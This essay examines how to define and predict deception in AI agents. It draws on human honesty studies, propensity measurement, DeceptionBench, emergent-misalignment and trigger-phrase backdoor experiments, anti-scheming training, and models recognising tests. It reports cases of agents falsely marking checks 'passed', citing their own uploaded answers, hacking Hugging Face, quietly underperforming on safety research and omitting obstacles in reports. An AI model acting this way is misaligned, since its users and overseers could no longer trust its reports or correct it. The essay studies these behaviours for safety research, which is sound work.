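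These results suggest that language models have separate states for facts, for lying and for other people's beliefs. Thormann thinks this is not yet enough to establish strategic deception, because it is unclear whether models represent how *their own* statements will affect a listener's beliefs, and whether any such representation influences what they write. He suggests looking for this representation as a model finishes a deceptive answer, and then interfering with the representation. If the model became worse at deceiving, that would be evidence that it had been acting on a g-belief about the listener.

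Other explanations of the same behaviour don't attribute beliefs to the model itself. Thormann cites Bender and colleagues, who describe language models as "stochastic parrots" that repeat patterns of language from their training data, and Shanahan and colleagues, who suggest that the models are playing characters.

An evaluator can partly test both explanations. If the reporting agent only repeats learned patterns, it should adapt badly to readers unlike any in its training data, such as one who trusts only reports that contain an invented code word. If it is playing a role, its reports should change with the role. It might misreport when told to act as an ambitious contractor but not when told to act as a careful auditor, even with the same tasks and ratings.

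Explaining the behaviour as role-play doesn't remove the need for mental terms. An actor playing Iago doesn't have to want to ruin anyone, but we would predict his next line from what Iago wants. Likewise, we might have to ask what the contractor believes and wants in order to predict its reports, even if the model playing the contractor believes and wants nothing. The behavioural definition applies whether or not the model has beliefs and wants, because the readers get the same false reports.

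## How well do measured tendencies predict behaviour in new situations?

A developer who knows how often the reporting agent misreported in tests still has to predict what it will do next month. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for about a century, and some of their earliest experiments tested honesty.

### Children who marked their own tests

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. In one kind of test, they secretly copied the children's answers, returned the papers for the children to mark, and then used the copies to see who had changed answers while marking. The reporting agent is in a similar position, since it reports on its own work to a reader who doesn't see the check.

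We usually think of honesty as a broad trait. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* says we probably wouldn't call someone honest if she told her friends the truth but consistently lied to her parents and teachers. Hartshorne and May found little sign of such a trait. The correlation between children's honesty in any two situations was only about 0.20, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

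A correlation of 0.20 between cheating on one test and cheating on another is weak. If half of the children cheat on each test, 60% of those who cheat on the first also cheat on the second, compared with 40% of those who don't cheat on the first.

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel came to a similar conclusion about personality in general. He found that measures of broad traits rarely correlated above about 0.30 with what people did in a particular situation. His book helped start a long dispute over whether traits or situations explain more of people's behaviour.

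The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris later used experiments from this dispute to argue that most people lack virtues such as compassion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes one in which people heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. 70% of those who were alone tried to help, compared with only 7% of those who were with a stranger who didn't react. In another experiment, 88% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped someone pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who hadn't found one. Researchers have struggled to replicate the dime result, but many other studies find that mood affects helping.

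Doris says a broad trait should have both *stability*, which means behaving the same way in similar situations, and *consistency*, which means behaving the same way across very different ones. Harman and Doris accept that many people have stable "local" traits, such as eating moderately at home. But they doubt that most people's behaviour is consistent enough for a broad trait like temperance, which would also cover restaurants, drinking and sex.

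By this distinction, 1,000 tests that all have an audit log measure the reporting agent's stability. They would show consistency only if they varied in other ways that affect its reports.

Laboratory results may also fail to carry over to ordinary life. Philpot and colleagues watched 219 security-camera recordings of aggression in public places in three countries, and at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. That figure is a share of incidents, so it doesn't directly contradict the 7% figure, which is a share of people. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four of them intervened. The share of incidents is useful for predicting whether a victim will get help, but predicting whether a particular bystander will help requires the share of bystanders who intervene.

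### What averages can predict

In 1979, Seymour Epstein replied to critics of traits that they had been trying to predict single acts. As *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* (2019) recounts, he showed for several kinds of behaviour that measurements become more reliable as researchers average over more occasions. The textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* explains that this happens because a person is sometimes a little more assertive than usual and sometimes a little less, and these variations tend to cancel out in an average.

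We can work out how much averaging would help with the honesty tests. Suppose that every pair of tests has the same correlation $r$. The correlation between a child's average on $k$ tests and her average on $k$ different tests is then

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If single tests correlate at $r = 0.20$, averages of 10 tests correlate at 0.71 and averages of 30 at 0.88. So even weakly related acts, averaged together, can predict a child's overall record well.

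Averaging helps much less with predicting a single new test. The correlation between an average of $k$ tests and one further test is

$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

For 10 tests this is 0.38, and it never exceeds $\sqrt{0.20}$, or about 0.45, however many tests we average.

*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that both sides were right. Traits only weakly predict what someone does at a given moment, but they predict that person's typical behaviour over long periods very well. This is encouraging for the developer, who mainly wants to know next month's rate of false reports, which is an average. It is less encouraging for an engineer who has to decide whether to trust one report about a bridge.

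The formulas also assume that the new tests are related to the old ones as closely as the old ones are to each other. Averaging over 30 arithmetic tests would give a good estimate of how often a child cheats at arithmetic, but it might be little help in predicting whether she steals. Averages therefore support predictions within the range of situations they cover, and the evidence from people is much weaker outside it.

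### Measuring a propensity in an AI system

Researchers have recently adapted methods from human testing to estimate the propensities of AI systems. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) represents a propensity as a number, θ, on a scale from roughly −3 to +3. For risk aversion, a positive θ means that the system tends to avoid risk, and a negative θ means that it tends to seek it. θ is *latent*, meaning that researchers cannot observe it directly and must infer it from the system's answers.

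Each test question, or *item*, has an interval of values of θ within which a system is likely to answer correctly. In one example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is the best choice. A system that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give this item an interval from −3 to 1.

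How strong a preference must be to cause a wrong answer depends on the stakes. Suppose a system prefers red to blue and has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong answer. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference leads to the wrong answer.

Standard models of ability use a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success keeps rising as ability increases. With a propensity, both too much and too little can lead to failure. The researchers therefore multiply two logistic curves, one that rises at the interval's lower limit $l$ and one that falls at its upper limit $u$:

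$$P(\text{correct}) = A\,\sigma\bigl(a(\theta-l)\bigr)\,\sigma\bigl(a(u-\theta)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $a$ sets how steep the curves are, and $A$ adjusts the height so that the chance of a correct answer is 1 in the middle of the interval. If $a$ is 1.65 for the item about money, a system in the middle, at θ = −1, would certainly choose correctly. The chance would be about 54% for a system at the upper limit of 1, and about 4% for a very cautious system at 3.

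To estimate a system's θ, the researchers give it many items with different intervals. They find the value of θ that makes the system's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

They did this for 12 language models and four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion, and overclaiming, which means answering confidently about things one doesn't know. Each propensity had about 250 easy multiple-choice items. Another language model, GPT-4.1, assigned the intervals using written guidelines. The researchers tested each model without a system prompt and with seven that told it to show the propensity to different degrees.

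The correlation between the instructed level and the measured level was at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and propensity, with exceptions such as 0.12 for one model's introversion. So θ describes a model together with its prompt, as does the reporting agent's rate of false reports.

### Testing the predictions on other benchmarks

The researchers also tested whether information about propensities helps predict performance on questions not written to measure them. They used six existing benchmarks, including questions from the SAT and the LSAT, the admission tests for American universities and law schools. They rated each question's 18 demands on a system's capabilities and the question's intervals for risk aversion, introversion and overclaiming. A simple statistical program then used these ratings to predict which questions a model would answer correctly.

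The predictions were scored using *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose we pick at random one question the model answered correctly and one it got wrong. AUROC is the chance that the program gave the first question the higher probability of success. A program that guesses at random scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

When the program predicted results on a benchmark it hadn't trained on, adding the propensity ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average across 12 models. This means the program would put about 19 more pairs in every 1,000 in the right order. AUROC rose for 10 of the 12 models, and a result at least this strong would occur by chance only about 0.7% of the time (p = 0.0068). When the program had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

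The improvement is small, but it came on unfamiliar tests, where the developer most needs help. However, the program used ratings of the *questions* rather than the models' measured values of θ. The result therefore shows that knowing which propensities a question involves helps to predict success, not that a model's θ from one test predicts its behaviour on another. The benchmarks also consist of questions with correct answers, and deception was not among the propensities.

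Overclaiming is the tendency closest to the reporting agent's problem. In another comparison, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. With a neutral prompt, adding ratings for overclaiming raised the average AUROC from 0.673 to 0.689. An overclaiming agent might write "passed" without seeing the result of the check. But misreporting a result it has seen could be a different tendency, and someone would have to test whether agents that do one also tend to do the other.

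In October 2026, some of the same researchers released a larger set of tests. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 8,376 items for 28 propensities. These propensities include Machiavellianism and the need for power, which is the tendency to seek personal impact or control, but not deception. The items cover high-risk settings such as financial advice and cybersecurity, with ten settings for each propensity.

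Romero and colleagues haven't yet used the items to measure any AI system's propensities. They checked whether a language model rating the finished items gave them the same intervals that another model had written them to fit. The intervals matched exactly for 30.5% of the items, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%. For psychopathy, only 6.2% matched exactly. Romero and colleagues point out that this agreement shows only internal consistency, because nobody independently knows the correct intervals. They leave to future research how stable the propensities are in agents and over long conversations.

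This approach gives a rule for projecting from tested cases to untested ones. It assumes that one number, θ, can summarise how a system responds to many different items. This assumption links the cases in the way that Carnap's law about substances linked one sugar lump to others. It may be false for some propensities, but it can be stated without referring to what the system believes. Answers that didn't fit any single value of θ would be evidence against it.

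### Deception under pressure

*DeceptionBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about deception. It tested 14 models in 150 scenarios covering business, healthcare, education, social life and entertainment. In one, a salesperson decides whether to hide a product's defect. The researchers ran each scenario without any inducement, then with a reward or a threat, and then over several turns in which a second model kept revising the prompt to encourage deception. GPT-4o judged whether each response was deceptive, and it agreed with the majority of human judges in 97.1% of a sample.

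The table gives the percentage of deceptive responses for five of the models.

| Model | No inducement | Pressure, one turn | Pressure, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 30.67 | 31.00 | 55.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 31.33 | 41.00 | 86.91 |
| Grok-3 | 42.00 | 49.67 | 79.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.67 | 63.00 | 91.30 |

A developer who knew only the rates in the first column would badly underestimate some of those in the last. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct have almost the same rate in the first column but differ by more than 30 percentage points in the last.

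Part of the increase may come from the model having more chances to deceive, since each multi-turn conversation continued until the model deceived or the conversation reached a limit. If a model had a 31% chance of deceiving on each turn and the turns were independent, about 84% of conversations with a limit of five turns would include a deception. So the increase for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct doesn't by itself show that pressure made it more deceptive on any given turn. For someone who talks to a model all day, though, the chance of being deceived at least once may matter more than the rate per turn.

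The order of the models by how often they deceive carries over better than their rates do. The rates that Huang and colleagues report for all 14 models give a correlation of 0.98 between deception without inducement and deception under pressure in one turn, and 0.88 when the pressure lasts several turns. Much of this comes from two Claude models with rates near zero. Without them, the correlations are 0.95 and 0.62.

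These figures are much higher than the 0.20 for schoolchildren, but each is a correlation between averages over 150 scenarios. By the formula above, averages over 150 tests would correlate at 0.97 even if single tests correlated at 0.20. The same scenarios also appear in each condition, so the results are better evidence about the effect of adding pressure to a familiar situation than about behaviour in a new kind of situation.

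Models also generally deceived less in scenarios about education and business than in those about entertainment and social life. GPT-4o's deception rate was about 20 percentage points higher when it played a self-interested character than when it assisted a user. The models were playing assigned roles, so the results may partly reflect how well each model plays a part. All 14 models are now old, so their particular rates are weak evidence about current systems.

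### Narrow training with broad effects

Even when evaluators have measured a model's behaviour carefully, later training can change that behaviour in settings that seem unrelated to the training. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI systems should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

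The researchers then changed the user's requests in the training examples, so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The assistant still wrote code with the same flaws, but this training didn't produce the hostile answers. Whether the model gave hostile answers to the new questions therefore depended on the context in which it learned to write flawed code.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with different training data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sport. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in very small models.

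So tendencies can sometimes spread much further than they would if a model had only a table of separate habits. But they aren't consistent enough for a developer to predict new behaviour confidently. Most of the answers weren't hostile, even to questions the researchers had selected, and the researchers couldn't have predicted which answers would be hostile just from knowing that the model wrote flawed code.

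In another version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues trained the model to write flawed code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent. Its hostility extended to many topics but depended on the phrase. An evaluator who didn't know about the phrase would miss this behaviour, just as tests with logs miss the log-dependent policy.

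One possible explanation of these results is that the model learned to *want* to harm people, which would fit the difference between secretly flawed code and code for a class. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, offers a more limited explanation. It reports a pattern of internal activity associated with morally questionable characters in the training text. Strengthening the pattern made a model give more misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced them. A developer can monitor such a pattern without deciding whether the model wants anything, but it is unclear how well the same pattern would predict behaviour in other models.

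### When a model recognises a test

Tests are less informative if a system behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models to avoid *covert actions*, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. They then evaluated the models on 26 kinds of test that differed from the training.

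After the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for the model o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. These figures suggest that the training carried over very well to new situations, but some of the improvement may not carry over to real use, because the models' written reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers raised or lowered how much the reasoning referred to being tested, the rate of covert actions moved in the opposite direction.

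Suppose the reporting agent misreports in 1% of tests and mentions being tested in its written reasoning in 80% of them. If it never misreports when it mentions being tested, it misreports in 5% of the remaining tests. For tasks that don't look like tests, 5% is a better estimate than 1%. It is still uncertain, because the two groups of tests may differ in other ways and the written reasoning may leave out things that affect the report.

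Models can often tell tests from real use. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort transcripts of both kinds. The best model they tested reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of humans. This is evidence of a capability, but it doesn't show how often models make the distinction without being asked, or whether their behaviour depends on it.

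### Predictions with and without beliefs

The strongest case for using mental states to predict behaviour comes from research on people. In a reply to Harman and Doris, the psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver reconsidered studies such as the one with the scream. They argued that many people fail to act in such situations because they are afraid of embarrassing themselves, and that the best explanation and prediction of what people do must include such causes.

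Someone who knows only that a passive stranger reduces helping can predict what will happen if we repeat the experiment. If Sabini and Silver are right about embarrassment, we can predict more. For example, people should help more often if the stranger can't see them. The mental explanation also applies to situations that look quite different from outside. We should expect embarrassment to stop people from speaking up in a meeting, even though nobody has screamed and there is no stranger in the room.

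According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Rachana Kamtekar holds that we should judge a person's consistency relative to that person's own values, goals and plans. A child who cheats in arithmetic but not in spelling may be cheating only in subjects that her parents ask about, a pattern we would miss if we grouped the tests by honesty. If other children have similar patterns of their own, their behaviour could be quite regular despite a correlation of 0.20.

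Both arguments support a weaker version of premise 4, that beliefs and goals are sometimes a *useful* rule for projecting to new situations. They don't show that it is the only rule that would work. Once we know the child's pattern, we can predict her cheating from a list of the subjects her parents ask about. Knowing her goal helps us find the list, and extend it if her parents start asking about history.

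In the AI experiments, the researchers based their predictions and comparisons on ratings of questions, prompt instructions, the number of turns, training data, and the models' internal activity or written reasoning. They could record all of these without deciding whether the model had beliefs. Huang and colleagues define deception as intentional and scored the models' stated thoughts as well as their responses. But they counted deceptive responses separately, so someone who rejects their talk of intentions can still use the rates in the table.

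Saying that a model recognises a test comes closest to requiring a claim about its mental states, for the same reason as saying that it responds to open-ended signs of monitoring. But if the model writes down its reasoning, an evaluator can use the sentence "this is probably a test" to predict its behaviour without assuming that the sentence expresses a belief.

None of these AI studies directly compared predictions from a system's supposed beliefs with the best predictions from observable features of its situation. A developer could make this comparison with the reporting agent. One team would list the features that had affected the agent's reports so far, and another would describe what the agent seemed to believe and want. Both teams would then predict its reports on several hundred new tasks, chosen by somebody else to be as unlike the old ones as possible. If the second team predicted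 much more accurately, even after the first had revised its list, that would be evidence for premise 4.

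## Which definitions can be used while the dispute about AI minds is open?

Until someone runs that comparison, a developer still has to describe the reporting agent somehow. Suppose the tests covered 1,000 failed checks, half of them with an audit log. The agent wrote "passed" for none of the logged failures and for 300 of the 500 unlogged ones. The developer could make any of four claims:

1. On tasks drawn from the same set as the tests, the agent misreports about 60% of unlogged failures.
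2. On 300 identified occasions, the agent wrote "passed" about a check that had failed.
3. The agent tends to misreport unlogged failures, including next month's, provided that next month's tasks resemble the tests in certain stated ways.
4. The agent registers that a check has failed, has the goal of a high rating, and misreports because it registers that nobody can compare its report with a log.

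### Keeping to the test results

The claim about tasks like the tests assumes only that the tests were a fair sample of a stated set and that the evaluators marked them correctly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports such a figure, which OpenAI published for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure comes from a "deployment simulation", in which researchers take real conversations with an earlier model and let the new model respond instead. On coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, Sol did something that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to" in about 0.25% of cases. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results.

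The standard refers to what a user would object to, so applying it doesn't require a view on Sol's mind. OpenAI also attributed the behaviour partly to "overeagerness to complete the task". Someone who thinks a model can't be eager can reject that explanation and still accept the rate of the behaviour.

Building a simulation from real conversations makes the test somewhat more like actual use. But OpenAI's employees are not typical customers, and the figure would still be correct if Sol behaved ten times worse on a hospital's billing system.

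Developers usually draw broader conclusions from such figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of Sol's successor, calls the new model the company's most aligned and says customers can delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. One piece of evidence is a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement on this test, but even zero cases in 100 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the claim "most aligned" covers far more than one test.

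A developer can limit its claims to the test results and still release the agent if it restricts the agent to tasks like those in the tests. For example, it could sell the agent only for work that produces an audit log. If customers can use the agent for anything, the developer also needs to know how the agent behaves on tasks unlike the tests, which a claim limited to the tests doesn't cover.

### Recording events

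A law on AI incidents, by contrast, has to specify what a company must report and by when. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. Such deadlines suit events better than tendencies, because a company can discover an event on a particular day, whereas evidence of a tendency builds up gradually.

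Most of the incidents on the list, such as unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, involve no deception. One clause, as given in a California State Assembly committee analysis, covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The clause excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), the model's conduct must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

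The word "uses" describes an event, but "to subvert" could describe either a result or a purpose. If it describes a result, the clause applies only when misleading output weakened the controls, which a developer can establish from its records. The clause would then leave out a model's failed attempt to disable its monitoring, which the state would presumably want to know about. If "to subvert" describes a purpose, failed attempts count, but the developer has to decide what the model was trying to do. Apollo Research's definition of strategic deception has the same difficulty.

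The condition about risk also concerns more than the event itself, because one incident can demonstrate an increased risk only if it is evidence of what the model may do later, in untested situations.

The clause would rarely apply to the reporting agent, because a customer who receives a false "passed" is not the agent's developer and most false reports have nothing to do with catastrophes. The clause might apply if the developer's own engineers used the agent to check their monitoring software and left a broken monitor in service because of a false report.

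Records of events can still be informative. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that had to name large lakes and support its answer with a web citation. It found the right names but no page to cite, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited itself. Anyone who followed the citation would think an independent source supported the answer. We can establish this from the upload and the citation, without asking what the agent wanted.

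The distinction between conduct and motive matters more in serious cases. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents shared exploits through an internal software repository and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators have documented what the agents did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, interpreted those records and concluded that the attack seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the agents' test was scored.

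A definition that covers only events has two weaknesses for the release decision. First, unless it excludes errors, it counts a false report that an agent copies from a faulty script as deception. Second, a list of 300 past false reports implies nothing about future ones. To predict next month's reports from that list, the developer has to add a claim about what the agent tends to do.

### Defending a claim about a tendency

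Psychologists who design tests have long had to justify the step from a score to a claim about a person. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two influential theorists of testing, held that the interpretation of a test's scores needs support, and that the test is not valid or invalid in itself. In Kane's approach, the person interpreting the scores sets out the interpretation as a series of inferences and gives evidence for each.

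For the reporting agent, the argument could have three steps:

1. *From reports to a score.* The evaluators correctly identified 300 false reports among 500 unlogged failures.
2. *From the score to similar tasks.* If the tests were a random sample, the rate for all tasks of the same kind is probably between 56% and 64%.
3. *From similar tasks to next month's.* Unlogged failures in real use resemble those in the tests in whatever affects the agent's reports.

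The third step is to assume that the agent's behaviour in tested situations carries over to untested ones, which is the assumption needed to answer the generalisation objection. This assumption is separate from the definition, so someone can accept that "tends to misreport" has a clear meaning and still reject the evidence that this agent tends to misreport.

Some evidence for the third step concerns how closely the tests match real use. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether Kevin can recognise forged vases from the Ming dynasty. If the testers use only Yuan vases, his success is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are similar enough. Harding and Sharadin recommend checking whether different tests of the same ability agree, and whether a test is distinct from tests of other abilities. The developer could hide the log in one test and state in another that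 there is no log, then compare the rates. It should also make sure the agent can find the result of the check, or the test may measure how well the agent searches for files.

A good result on a test built after training is better evidence about new situations, because the test can't have shaped the model directly. When OpenAI amended the GPT-6 Astra system card in September, it clarified which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training.

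Evidence can also come from how a tendency arose. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI investigated complaints that GPT-6 Astra was secretly doing worse work on AI safety research. The model completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in scenarios about safety testing, compared with 16% in scenarios about basic capabilities. This gap is weak evidence by itself, because one set of scenarios may have been harder. But OpenAI found a grading tool that scored hidden refusals higher than open ones, and suspected that safety training had accidentally rewarded the model for quietly avoiding contentious work. The company found no evidence that the model had deliberately sabotaged the research.

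This history supports a way to predict the model's behavior in untested situations without referring to its intentions. If the grading tool caused the problem, then on other topics where training rewarded hidden refusals, the model should underperform without saying so, and it should do this much less on topics where training didn't reward them. OpenAI could test both predictions without settling whether a model can commit sabotage.

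The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary for developers, treats model capabilities and model propensities as separate sources of systemic risk, and it lists power-seeking among the propensities. Romero and colleagues cite the Code in support of using propensities to explain and predict what AI systems do. They also find "propensity" less loaded than "alignment". Under California's clause, a developer can wait for an incident and then ask whether it qualifies, but assessing propensities requires it to predict behavior before any incident, so it needs an argument for the third step.

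That argument may fail even when a developer makes it carefully. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card reports that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. He thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always recognise a test unless OpenAI changes course. If he is right, tests and real use will always differ in at least one way that could affect the model's behaviour, and running more tests of the same kind won't remove that difference.

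A developer can respond by stating the assumption more narrowly, for example that the agent's reports don't depend on whether a task looks like a test. The developer could then look for evidence in records of real use. But if the agent responds to an open-ended range of signs that someone is monitoring it, the developer may be unable to say how the relevant situations are alike without referring to what the agent believes.

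### Admitting belief-like and goal-like states

In that case it is better to refer to such states openly. The developer could use Thormann's g-beliefs and g-desires, which even a thermostat has, and say that it is not attributing consciousness or full human beliefs to the agent. The developer would still be assuming that the agent has separate states for the result of the check and for its aim.

The claim that an agent aims at high ratings allows predictions that a claim about unlogged failures doesn't. Such an agent might delete a log before writing its report, or work in a way that produces no log. A developer who had recorded only how the agent behaves with and without logs would have no particular reason to test for either.

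Researchers sometimes include such states in their definitions without saying so. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines covert actions as the "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". If "deliberate" is a real condition, evaluators need evidence that the model acted deliberately, and they should be able to name cases of withholding that don't count as covert actions. Otherwise, the definition would be clearer without the word.

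Ryder (2026), in *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models*, aims to define epistemic betrayal without referring to inner mental states. Ryder defines it as the "selection and management" of misleading outputs when a more transparent alternative was available and people depended on the system for knowledge. Either a learned habit or the effect of a g-desire could count as selection in a weak sense. The two would lead to different predictions about how the system would treat a new reader, so a developer using the definition would have to specify which one it meant.

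The main risk in naming a goal is naming the wrong one. The 300 false reports fit an agent that aims at high ratings, but they also fit one that aims to finish quickly, if reporting a failure means repeating the task. The two agents would behave differently if "failed" ended the task and "passed" led to another hour of checks. Before relying on either goal, the developer would have to run tests like this one and rule out that the reports came from a collection of habits instead of a goal. For most agents, it is therefore sensible to start with a tendency and a stated projecting assumption, and to add goals only when they improve the predictions.

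### Acting without settling the question

A developer doesn't have to believe that the agent is deceptive in order to restrict it. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent is dangerous in some specified sense, such as misreporting to customers often enough to cause serious harm. If the developer restricts a harmless agent, it pays a needless cost $c$. If it fails to restrict a dangerous one, it suffers a loss $L$ that the restriction would have avoided. The expected cost of restricting is $(1-p)c$, and the expected cost of not restricting is $pL$. Restriction therefore pays when

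$$pL > (1-p)c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

With $c = 1$ and $L = 99$, the threshold is $1/100$, or 1%. A developer who is 95% confident that the agent is safe would reasonably say they believe it is safe. The developer should still restrict the agent, because restricting it has an expected loss of 0.95 and not restricting it has an expected loss of 4.95.

The rule also makes the dispute about minds less urgent. Suppose the developer thinks that the agent has an 8% chance of being dangerous if it has goals, and a 2% chance if it has only habits. Both figures are above the 1% threshold, so restricting the agent is the better choice either way. If the figures were 5% and 0.5%, the answer would depend on whether the agent has goals, but the developer could still act on a weighted average. With a 30% chance that the agent has goals, the probability of danger is 0.3 × 5% +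 0.7 × 0.5% = 1.85%, which is above the threshold.

Critics can object that this rule would justify restricting almost anything, perhaps even a spelling checker. If someone claims that a false report might contribute to a disaster 999,999 times as bad as a needless restriction, the threshold falls to one in a million. Nobody could show by testing that the agent is that safe, because it would take about three million tests without a false report just to bring the upper bound on its rate of false reports down to one in a million.

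Part of the reply is that $L$ is the loss a *particular restriction* would avoid, not the worst loss anyone can imagine. A restriction that avoids nothing has an $L$ of zero and is never worth imposing. Different restrictions also have different thresholds. Suppose that, if the agent is safe, providing a log for every task would waste 1 unit and holding back the release would waste 40. Suppose also that either would avoid a loss of 60 if the agent is dangerous. The thresholds are then about 1.6% and 40%, so with a 5% chance of danger, the developer should provide the logs and release the agent.

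The cost $c$ can also be large. Saachi Jain of OpenAI told reporters that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain described a balance between keeping a model within its bounds and stopping it from becoming lazy when it meets obstacles, according to reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's interview.

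This reply is good enough for the reporting agent, whose false reports cause harm that a developer can estimate. It is less convincing when someone combines an enormous loss with a probability that nobody can check, because the guess then determines the rule's answer. The developer can at least require evidence about this particular agent, such as a higher rate of false reports than its predecessor.

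OpenAI had evidence of that kind in September when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown more deception than its predecessor in tests. reporter.gr notes that the model was also better than earlier ones at finishing demanding tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a real improvement by holding it back. It did not yet know what had gone wrong. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to investigate the cause, keep the same base model and train later versions with rewards for the correct behaviour. To make the decision, OpenAI had to compare test results and judge that they would carry over to users, but it did not have to establish what the model intended.

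The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its reports on its work are not clearly better than those of GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. In the passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception". Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show whether the new model reports its work more honestly than the cancelled one. The release does show that OpenAI will put out a model with a known weakness in its reports, so a customer who relies on those reports has to work out her own threshold.
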